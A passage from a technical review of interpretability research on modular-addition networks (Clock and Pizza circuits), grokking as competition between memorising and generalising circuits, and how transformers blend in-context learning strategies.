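Its three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and the Pizza formula shows how their shares should vary from input to input. When two numbers differ by 1, the factors are 0.62, 0.99 and 0.70, so all three circles contribute. When they differ by 10, the factors are 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13, so nearly all of the contribution comes from the first circle. Because 59 is prime, each circle's factor takes the same 30 values over all differences, ranging from 0.03 to 1 in steps of less than 0.06. The formula therefore describes a weighted blend of the circles, with no gap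 that would divide the inputs into groups.

Each main circle also had a companion with twice its frequency. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, but on a circle with 60° between neighbours they land on the same spot, so their midpoint is at the edge. The companion adds

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

to the logit, which helps most where the main circle fails. The companions reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own, and removing them from the finished network lowered its accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early to cover for the main circles, and that weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, later prunes them.

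### How the MLP layer doubles an angle

The Pizza account described what the MLP layer computes, but its evidence came from running the layer on every input. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons perform this computation in constant-attention networks with p = 59.

Each of the 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency. Let s = w(a+b)/2, the angle of the midpoint. A neuron with phase φ receives an input proportional to cos(s + φ), and its effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, and this is what doubles the angle. If the phases are spread evenly, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all values of φ from −π to π:

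∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. In the main network, the estimates were off by 3% to 5%. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. So although each neuron switches on and off, the layer as a whole carries out a smooth procedure.

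Yip and colleagues also found a result that the two-algorithm account doesn't easily explain. Constant attention should make these networks Pizzas, but the Clock formula fitted their logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The score of 0.86 is weak evidence for a Pizza because the formulas overlap. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that either formula explains 81% of the variance in logits generated by the other.

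The companion circles cause the mismatch. ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the part of the logits that comes from |x| fits the Pizza formula with an R² of 0.99. But most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds a term with the same form as a companion circle. A companion half as strong as the main circle would keep the combined factor between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, instead of letting it fall to 0, so the output would look much like a Clock's. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 2 in the earlier experiments, which may be why more of the companions' influence remained.

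So a network can resemble a Pizza in its middle layers and a Clock in its output. The weights that combine the circles are also more even than the pure Pizza formula implies.

### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza circuits implement the same abstract algorithm, though they accept that the circuits may work very differently. They compare this to writing the same search procedure with different data structures.

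The plan resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that if no two factors share a divisor greater than 1, the remainders from dividing by each factor determine any number smaller than their product. Suppose the modulus is 91, or 7 × 13, so the answer is between 0 and 90. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by one of the factors.

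A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors that would give exact cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly. Consider a neuron with frequency 17 that responds most strongly to 0. Since 17 × 7 = 2 × 59 + 1, adding 7 moves a number around the circle twice plus only 1/59 of a turn. The neuron therefore responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and then to 14 and 45. Its response is imprecise evidence that the answer is in a certain set, and neurons with other frequencies provide evidence for other sets. The right answer is the number that best fits all of this evidence.

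Not many frequencies are needed. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network draws m frequencies at random for modulus n, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

This gives 4 frequencies when n is 59 and 8 when n is 5,900, for a 50% chance of a lead worth a tenth of the maximum logit. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, which used about n/2.

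The account covers networks with one to four layers and a wide range of training settings. In most of these networks, replacing the neurons with simple wave formulas left accuracy at 100%, although the later layers of transformers needed more complex waves than the first layer.

The unification is partly a matter of definition. McCracken and colleagues note that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so a Clock and a Pizza would both qualify no matter how much they differed otherwise. The logarithmic growth is more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee it. Another more informative result is that networks trained with n = 66 preferred frequencies that divide 66, which produce exact cosets.

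### Discs and tori

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the supposed Clocks and Pizzas match even in the details of their first MLP layer.

They grouped the neurons in that layer by frequency and treated each group's inputs, before the ReLU, as one representation of the pair (a, b). In the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in such a group. In both models, the 3,481 pairs formed a flat disc, arranged in the same way as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm.

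Their theorem explains why. It assumes that each neuron in a group receives

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′)

where θa and θb are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are the neuron's phases for them. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

cos φ · (cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ · (sin θa + sin θb)

All neurons in the group are then mixtures of the same two quantities, twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the pairs (a, b) lie on a disc however many neurons there are. If the phases are independent, the group carries four quantities (cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb), and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, formed by one circle for a and another for b. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

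The theorem also assumes that both phases have the same probability distribution, which is plausible because a + b equals b + a, and that they can take a continuous range of values. But the crucial assumption is the formula for the neurons, which adds a term that depends on a to a term that depends on b. A Clock would already have multiplied such terms by this stage, so the theorem rules out the Clock by assumption, and the argument depends on whether real neurons fit the formula. McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer neurons fit it closely. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that in networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also contain a Clock-like term. They conclude that attention multiplies, but only weakly.

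The difference between a disc and a torus is gradual, although the theorem distinguishes only between equal phases and all other cases. If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle D, a fraction cos²(D/2) of its variation lies in the two dimensions of the disc. This share is 100% when D = 0, 97% at 20° and 50% at 90°, and averages 50% when the phases are independent. The 99% in the published models corresponds to phases that typically differ by less than about 12°.

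The larger experiments recorded which pair (a, b) each neuron responded to most strongly in 703 trained networks. With constant or ordinary attention, these pairs clustered near a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. The distributions for the two kinds of attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart in maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance between distributions. Networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed tori, and their distribution was about 0.2 away from both of the others.

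### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides measure different parts of the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe what enters the first MLP layer, while the older metrics describe the output and how it responds to changes at the input. Networks that share a disc in the middle can have different outputs, as the companions in Yip and colleagues' networks illustrate. Networks that behave alike on all 3,481 pairs can also have different gradients, because gradients measure responses to small changes in the input, and the changed input may not correspond to any actual number.

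Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither of the older metrics always distinguished which kind of attention an individual network of theirs had. This is a good reason not to sort networks into two types using a cut-off. But they overstate the similarity when they call the two kinds of attention very close under all metrics. The distance between them was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which their own table labels a very strong difference. Attention does change the computation, though probably more by shifting its proportions than by replacing one algorithm with another.

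The number of algorithms also depends on the level of description. There may be only one at the level of the general plan. The geometry of the first layer can be a disc or a torus, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count as one solution because a disc is a flattened torus. The learned frequencies are spread roughly evenly over the possible values, so the individual circles differ with every random seed and have to be worked out separately for each network.

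Papers from 2026 have not settled the question. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the Clock and Pizza as qualitatively different algorithms that small changes in training can produce. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites them as evidence of multiple solutions but also credits the approximate Chinese Remainder account with unifying them.

The most relevant new data come from Sager and colleagues, who trained networks with p = 31 under many learning rules, meaning different ways of turning errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to generalisation produced Clock-like networks, with a distance irrelevance of at least 0.97, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula explained almost no extra variance. The networks differed in how widely they spread the computation across neurons. Under one rule they used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 first-layer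 neurons, and under another they used 254. So networks can share an algorithm and still differ greatly in the circuit that carries it out.

But this doesn't show that Pizzas are rare. Sager and colleagues' networks received the two numbers side by side, and this design also gave a torus and high distance irrelevance in the earlier work. The Clock formula explained only about half of the variance in the logits of most of their networks, although in the two versions they tested, it was enough to pick the right answer for every unseen pair.

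The dispute matters for larger models because researchers have found similar circular representations in them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports strong evidence that language models combine such representations when they add, but could not isolate the step that combines them. It also notes the possibility that the Clock is only one of several methods the models use together.

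The outcome of this debate matters less than the names suggest for whether one network uses separate strategies. Neither side claims that a network uses the Clock for some pairs of numbers and the Pizza for others. Even the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues thought possible would run both on every pair, with some circles working one way and some the other.

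## Does grokking replace one solution with another?

Modular addition is also a standard task for studying grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen data late in training. The usual explanation is that the network first memorises the training pairs and later replaces this solution with a general one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes grokking this way, but several other papers from 2026 explain similar learning curves without assuming a second circuit.

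### Tracking two solutions during training

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network did this by adding angles on circles, using five frequencies. Once they knew these frequencies, the researchers could look for the general solution earlier in training. They treated the logits for all pairs as a sum of waves. The general solution uses only the waves at the five key frequencies, whereas memorised answers should use waves at many frequencies.

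They then computed the network's loss, a measure of prediction error, in two altered versions of the network. Restricted loss is the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and it measures how well the general solution works alone. Excluded loss is the loss with only the key frequencies removed. The researchers measured it on the training pairs, where a low value means that the network can still answer from memory. Training fell into three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data.

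| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit was therefore growing for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. Training loss stayed low while this circuit formed, even as the network came to rely on different frequencies to answer the training examples. Nanda and colleagues infer that the network moved smoothly from one solution to the other. However, their measures can only be calculated after training, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

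*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to show how a gradual change can cause a sudden jump. On a training pair, both circuits add to the logit of the right answer. On an unseen pair, the general circuit still adds to the right answer's logit, but the memorising circuit adds to a wrong answer's. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the two circuits' contributions always add up to 12.

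| General circuit | Memorising circuit | Probability of the right answer, training pair | Probability of the right answer, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.9% | 44% |
| 8 | 4 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 2 | 99.9% | 99% |

Most of the improvement on unseen pairs comes as the general circuit's contribution rises from 4 to 8, and performance on the training pairs does not change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives a similar account of real networks, in which "noise" from the memorised solution interferes with the general one until cleanup.

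### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

Varma and colleagues explain the change by efficiency. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Training with weight decay minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once every training answer is right, making all the logits larger still reduces the prediction loss, because the network becomes more confident. But larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training can therefore reduce the total by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even though accuracy on the training data is already perfect.

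This produces grokking if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In simulations of the toy model, the network never generalised when the general circuit was less efficient, and it generalised without a delay when the two circuits were equally fast to learn.

The general circuit's advantage should depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, so it needs a larger norm to keep its logits at the same level, while a general circuit already handles new examples without extra norm. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets and less efficient for large ones, and the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Changing the strength of weight decay should not move this point, because it scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

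Varma and colleagues derive two new predictions from this account. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size, it should return to memorising, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network might keep both circuits and reach only middling accuracy on unseen data, which they call semi-grokking.

Whether the weaker circuit survives depends on how logits grow with weights. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ, and that both circuits give the same logits on the training data. Varma and colleagues proved that the most efficient circuit takes everything if κ is at least 2. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a strength proportional to

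P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

where P is the norm it needs to produce a standard logit. With κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit that needs twice the norm, the general circuit ends up eight times as strong, but the memorising circuit never disappears. Taken literally, the theorem rules out lasting mixtures in ReLU networks with two or more layers and no constant terms, because κ equals the number of layers. But real circuits need not give identical logits, so the question needs experiments.

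### Testing the predictions

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on datasets so large that the general solution produced almost all of the logits. As they predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grew, and the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random seed, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

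To test for ungrokking, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on only a subset. Accuracy on the removed pairs fell sharply to near zero once the subset was small enough, and the threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. This strongly supports the theory, because the second round of training included no new examples that could have overwritten what the networks had learned. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and symmetry tasks, and in most of them the threshold was again nearly independent of weight decay.

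Semi-grokking was harder to produce. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it.

The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. A network's training history evidently affects which circuits it finds. Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, and speculate that gradient descent favours efficient circuits in some other way.

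### Sparse and dense subnetworks

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found signs of competition in a different task. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them. The network had to discover which three. It had 1,000 hidden neurons, and the researchers removed those with the smallest weights until some prediction changed. The number of neurons left measures how many the network's answers depended on.

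This number fell by orders of magnitude as the network grokked. In five runs, only six or eight neurons remained. The average norm of these neurons was similar to that of the others until shortly before the jump, when it started growing rapidly while the others' norms shrank. These neurons alone could reproduce the full network's predictions after grokking, but not before.

Merrill and colleagues describe a sudden switch from a dense subnetwork to a sparse one. The switch may be less sudden inside the network, because the prediction is the sign of a sum, which can flip abruptly when the terms change gradually. A few neurons determine the sign, but the others may still contribute to the sum.

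The dense subnetwork's "memorising" solution seems to have included the general rule that a + b equals b + a, so it was not a pure lookup table either. When Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs before grokking matched the share of those pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training pair.

### When there is a delay, and how long it lasts

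Some networks never go through a separate memorising phase. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division with how long they took to memorise a set of random labels containing the same amount of information. Memorisation time depended mainly on the fraction f of a model's storage capacity that the labels would fill, and was roughly

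12 · e^(11.1f) epochs

This gives a memorisation time of about 3,100 epochs when the labels fill half the capacity, but only 37 when they fill a tenth. Large models therefore memorise quickly and generalise later. Small models generalised without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the labels, because memorising would have taken them longer than generalising.

Across ten moduli, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller. Memorisation and generalisation may also overlap in training, so a network that generalises without delay may still have memorised some of its training data.

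Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small MLPs under 384 combinations of settings. In the 297 runs that grokked, the time T to reach high accuracy on unseen data roughly followed

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where H is the network's width, D the fraction of pairs used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training data made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times faster.

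Theoretical work predicts that weight decay has a stronger effect. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derive a delay proportional to 1/λ. In the first paper's experiments, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six. A simple 1/λ law predicts a factor of ten, and Kataria's formula predicts 4.4.

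Kataria also conjectures that memorisation is stable below a weight decay of about 1, but all ten networks trained with a weight decay of 0.1 in the *Norm-Separation* experiments grokked. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that keeping the weight norm high delays grokking but doesn't prevent it. Some networks that appear never to generalise may just need more training.

These laws support the idea that weight decay controls how quickly grokking happens, but they don't show that weight decay replaces one circuit with another. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that the same relation between delay and weight decay holds in models whose internal features never change.

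### Grokking without a second circuit

A linear model shows how this can happen. If it has more weights than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on any training prediction. Fitting the data never changes these combinations, so only weight decay can shrink their random starting values. In the simplest case, each step multiplies these values by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and weight decay λ of 1, they halve about every 693 steps. Predictions on unseen data depend on these values, so they stay poor until the values have shrunk. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this mechanism exactly for linear models and found that the delay in modular addition followed the predicted scaling.

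Grokking may not require memorisation either. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduced a delayed, abrupt improvement in a linear network that could not memorise its noisy training data. The paper suggests that "grokking" may refer to several phenomena.

In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied regression with far more features than examples. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data perfectly, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients determines which set the method selects. They proved that a small change in the penalty can move the solution from a dense set that predicts no better than always guessing zero to the true sparse set, while training error stays essentially zero. Generalisation can therefore change abruptly in a model with only one set of coefficients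 and no competing circuits. However, the theorem compares different penalties, not different moments in training, and the supporting experiments on transformers agree with the theory only qualitatively.

Together, these results show that a grokking curve alone does not establish that one circuit replaced another. However, they do not overturn the evidence from Nanda and colleagues that the modular addition network changed how it handled the same inputs. Its training answers depended first on one set of frequencies and later on another, whereas the part that fades in Kim's linear model has no effect on the training predictions.

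On other tasks, grokking may not replace one solution with another. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to answer questions that require combining two facts, such as "When was Barack's wife born?" The transformers reused the same weights in successive layers. For facts that the network had practised combining, the intermediate answer (here, "Michelle") appeared in the middle layers both before and after grokking. Grokking extended this path through the intermediate answer to facts that the network had learned only separately. Networks given extra practice at combining those facts learned the same path without the long delay.

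When a network was trained on another version of the data, its accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but it reached the correct answers without going through the intermediate one. So the same accuracy curve can accompany different internal changes. However, the test shows only that an intermediate answer is present, and two networks could still differ in how they produce or use it.

### Two circuits acting on one input

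In modular addition, the evidence favours a weighted blend of the two solutions during the transition. Varma and colleagues split the correct answer's logit into a part that matched the general algorithm and a remainder that they attributed to memorisation. In one training run, both parts grew between epochs 200 and 1,500. The general part then overtook the memorising part, which was close to zero by epoch 4,000. Both circuits therefore supported the correct answer on a training example at the same time, in proportions that changed over time. These measurements tend to overstate the general circuit's contribution, and they don't show how much the proportions varied between examples.

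Networks can also keep both circuits permanently. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with 35% of the training labels randomised. Without weight decay, the networks memorised the false labels and still answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly. Some neurons had regular, wave-like weights and others had irregular ones. Removing the irregular neurons reduced accuracy on the false labels but not on unseen pairs. Removing the wave-like neurons did the reverse.

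Both groups of neurons affected the same inputs, although the ablation results look like those expected of separate modes. Removing the irregular neurons improved accuracy on correctly labelled data, so they had been interfering with inputs that the general circuit could handle. Under stronger weight decay, the irregular neurons almost disappeared and the network gave the true answers even for the falsely labelled pairs. The general circuit can therefore process those pairs too, and in the mixed network the memorising neurons probably had to outweigh its output.

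The division into two groups of neurons does not hold for every network. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks with up to 80% false labels. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights recovered almost perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, while the remaining frequencies mostly preserved the false labels. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well because many neurons took part in both solutions. An auditor who ablated neurons one at a time could therefore miss a general solution.

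## Do transformers switch between in-context learning algorithms or average them?

In-context learning is learning a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Memorising and generalising solutions compete here too. For some simple tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal memoriser and an ideal generaliser would predict from any prompt. They can then compare a transformer's predictions with both to see whether it behaves like one of them or like a mixture.

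### The memorising and generalising predictors

Many of these experiments use Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A table called a transition matrix lists these probabilities. Researchers generate K chains at random and train a small transformer on sequences that each come from one of them. The transformer has to predict every next state without being told which chain produced the sequence. The researchers then test it on new sequences from the same K chains and on sequences from new chains.

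Memorising here means storing the tasks, not the individual sequences, because sequences almost never repeat. The memorising predictor stores all K training tasks. It calculates each task's probability given the sequence so far, then averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The generalising predictor stores only the distribution the tasks came from, so it has to estimate the current task from the sequence.

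Predicting the colour of balls drawn from an urn is a simpler task of the same kind. Suppose that training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and that 6 of the first 10 balls in a new sequence are red. The first urn is 16 times as likely as the second to produce this, so the memorising predictor gives a 0.76 chance that the next ball is red. If every proportion of red balls was equally likely in advance, the generalising predictor gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.58. After 60 red balls in 100, the two predictions are 0.80 and 0.60. If the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, the memorising predictor is less accurate after 100 draws than after 10.

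### Behaviour as a weighted average

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed that a transformer's output is an average of the two predictors:

prediction = p·M + (1 − p)·G, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

M is the memorising predictor's answer and G the generalising predictor's. The weight p is a posterior probability, which means the probability of the memorising predictor after taking the training data into account. The quantity η is its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and depends on two opposing terms:

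η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. To estimate ΔK, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, raised each compressed size to a power β, and took the difference. The constants α, β and γ are free parameters.

Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates. This favours the generalising predictor, which does not have to store any tasks. The loss term grows with training and eventually favours the memorising predictor, so a network can generalise for a while and then lose the ability, which researchers call transience. This reverses the usual order in grokking because storing the tasks improves predictions even on new sequences from the training tasks.

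Setting η to zero gives the time at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

With more tasks, the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so N* rises faster than it would if only ΔK changed. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would quadruple N*.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification task. They fitted its three constants to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, then used the fitted formula to predict the networks' outputs at the remaining checkpoints. Across 72 combinations of task and network settings, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs on regression. It matched 92% of their answers on classification, and its rank correlation with their outputs on urns was 0.97.

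This is an impressive fit for three constants, but it covers only the networks' outputs on sequences from the training tasks. The researchers did not examine the networks' weights, and they leave open how a network combines the two solutions when it processes a prompt.

### Why a gradual change looks like a switch

The weight p follows the same S-shaped curve as the gate in the earlier example, so it changes smoothly but can look like a switch. If η rises evenly from −10 to 10 over a training run, p lies between 0.1 and 0.9 for only 22% of the run. Of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, about two would look like mixtures and the other eight like pure memorisers or pure generalisers.

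The formula therefore predicts two large regions with a narrow boundary, even though it changes smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in real networks, where behaviour changed fastest near the boundary. A diagram with two distinct regions is therefore not evidence against averaging. Evidence for separate mechanisms would have to come from inside the network, or from a transition more abrupt than the formula allows.

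### Four algorithms in one type of network

A network can predict a Markov chain using either the frequency of each state or the frequency of each transition between states. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) combined this choice with the choice between memorising and generalising to get four algorithms. They define an algorithmic phase as a range of training conditions in which one algorithm explains the network's outputs.

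They trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each. For each checkpoint, they found the weighted average of the four algorithms that best matched the network's outputs. The squared error was typically about 0.001 and rose to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases. As a control, they added four arbitrary predictors, which received almost no weight.

With 64 chains, the network first generalised from state frequencies and then, fairly suddenly, from transition frequencies. After about a thousand steps, it slowly shifted to memorisation. Weights fitted only to sequences from training chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. Near the boundaries, the network's attention patterns closely resembled averages of the patterns on either side, which suggests that the blending is not limited to the outputs.

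In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced the four phases and looked for the circuit behind each. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the prediction changed.

| Algorithm | Evidence it takes from the sequence | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen (generalising) | How often each state occurs | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP layer turns the average into a prediction |
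| 2-Gen (generalising) | How often each state follows another | The first attention layer adds information about the previous state to each position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them |
| 1-Mem (memorising) | How often each state occurs | The two MLP layers combine the same average with the current state to retrieve a stored transition matrix |
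| 2-Mem (memorising) | How often each state follows another | The first attention and MLP layers encode each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages these codes, and the second MLP layer uses the average to retrieve a stored matrix |

The 2-Gen circuit is a version of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier match for the current token and uses what came next.

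### Evidence for separate circuits and for blending

Several of Gibson and colleagues' results support the view that transformers use separate mechanisms. Training loss levelled off near the losses of particular predictors, so networks spent long periods close to one algorithm. With many chains, networks switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. The two transition-based circuits use the second attention layer in incompatible ways, since one attends to a few matching positions and the other spreads its attention over the whole sequence.

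Training outcomes were also close to all-or-nothing when K was near 94. Of 64 networks trained on the same distribution of chains from different random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and the rest did not form one within 50,000 steps. However, this variation is between training runs, not between inputs.

Gibson and colleagues explain the all-or-nothing outcome with a formula for blending:

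prediction ≈ θ·A + (1 − θ)·B

The network averages the predictions of two circuits, A and B, with weights θ and 1 − θ. Training raises θ when A gives the correct next state a higher probability than B does. Each circuit's learning signal is proportional to its weight, so at θ = 0.9 the signal is scaled by 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. A small early lead can therefore grow until the other circuit hardly learns. This means that a network that averages its circuits throughout training can still produce separate outcomes, with either A or B dominating.

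They tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit learned. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the number of chains needed for it to prevail over memorisation. Giving the second MLP layer the chain's identity, which sped up memorisation, raised that number about tenfold.

Other transitions were gradual. Networks drifted from 1-Mem to 2-Mem, and networks that had learned 2-Gen from a moderate number of chains later drifted to 2-Mem. The circuits also overlap, because both transition-based algorithms begin with the same attention to the previous state.

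The 2-Mem circuit shows how one mechanism can look like many strategies. The average that its second attention layer produces is called a task vector, because it indicates which chain generated the sequence. Plotted task vectors from a network trained on 64 chains formed a separate cluster for each chain. The same circuit produced and decoded all of these vectors, but someone who saw only the clusters might report 64 strategies. In a network trained on 128 chains, replacing one sequence's task vector with another's made the network predict according to the other sequence's chain.

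Conversely, two different circuits can match the same ideal predictor, so a good fit to that predictor does not identify the circuit. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out an induction head. With a large enough internal representation and enough chains, the network still learned to generalise from transitions by using task vectors.

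### Strategies that share parts

A different task gives clearer evidence of overlap. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two characters with their labels, then a new image of one of them for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either match the new image to a labeled one in the prompt or use the label it had learned in training.

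The networks first learned to match images and copy the label beside the match. They later moved to a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the network remembers which label goes with each character but can use that memory only if the right label appears in the prompt. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers swapped the labels in the prompt. A network that matches images gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original.

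Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, with the balance shifting towards memory. At one point, the network gave the swapped label half the time. It might have blended the two strategies almost equally on every prompt, or it might have switched between separate modes, with each strategy clearly dominating on half the prompts. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the distribution of the network's preferences across individual prompts.

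The two strategies used nearly the same second layer, which finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. The first layer changed. At first, its heads passed information about each image to the label after it, so the second layer could find the label beside the matching image. Later, each position in the first layer attended mainly to itself, and the second layer selected the label that the character had during training.

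Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping layers between checkpoints of one training run. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier networks hardly changed their behaviour, except in networks from the very start of training. Holding the first layer fixed at a given checkpoint stopped the strategy from changing.

Sharing a layer also helped the first strategy to develop. When the researchers changed the labels in every sequence, so that only matching could work, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and describe it with a small model whose loss is

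(matching error + μ) × (memory error) + α · ‖a‖² · ‖d‖²

Here a and d are lists of numbers that stand for the two uses of the first layer, and each belongs to only one strategy. Both errors also depend on two shared lists, which stand for the second layer. The last term penalises keeping both a and d. If μ is above zero, only the memory strategy can bring the total to zero, so training ends with that strategy even when matching is faster to learn.

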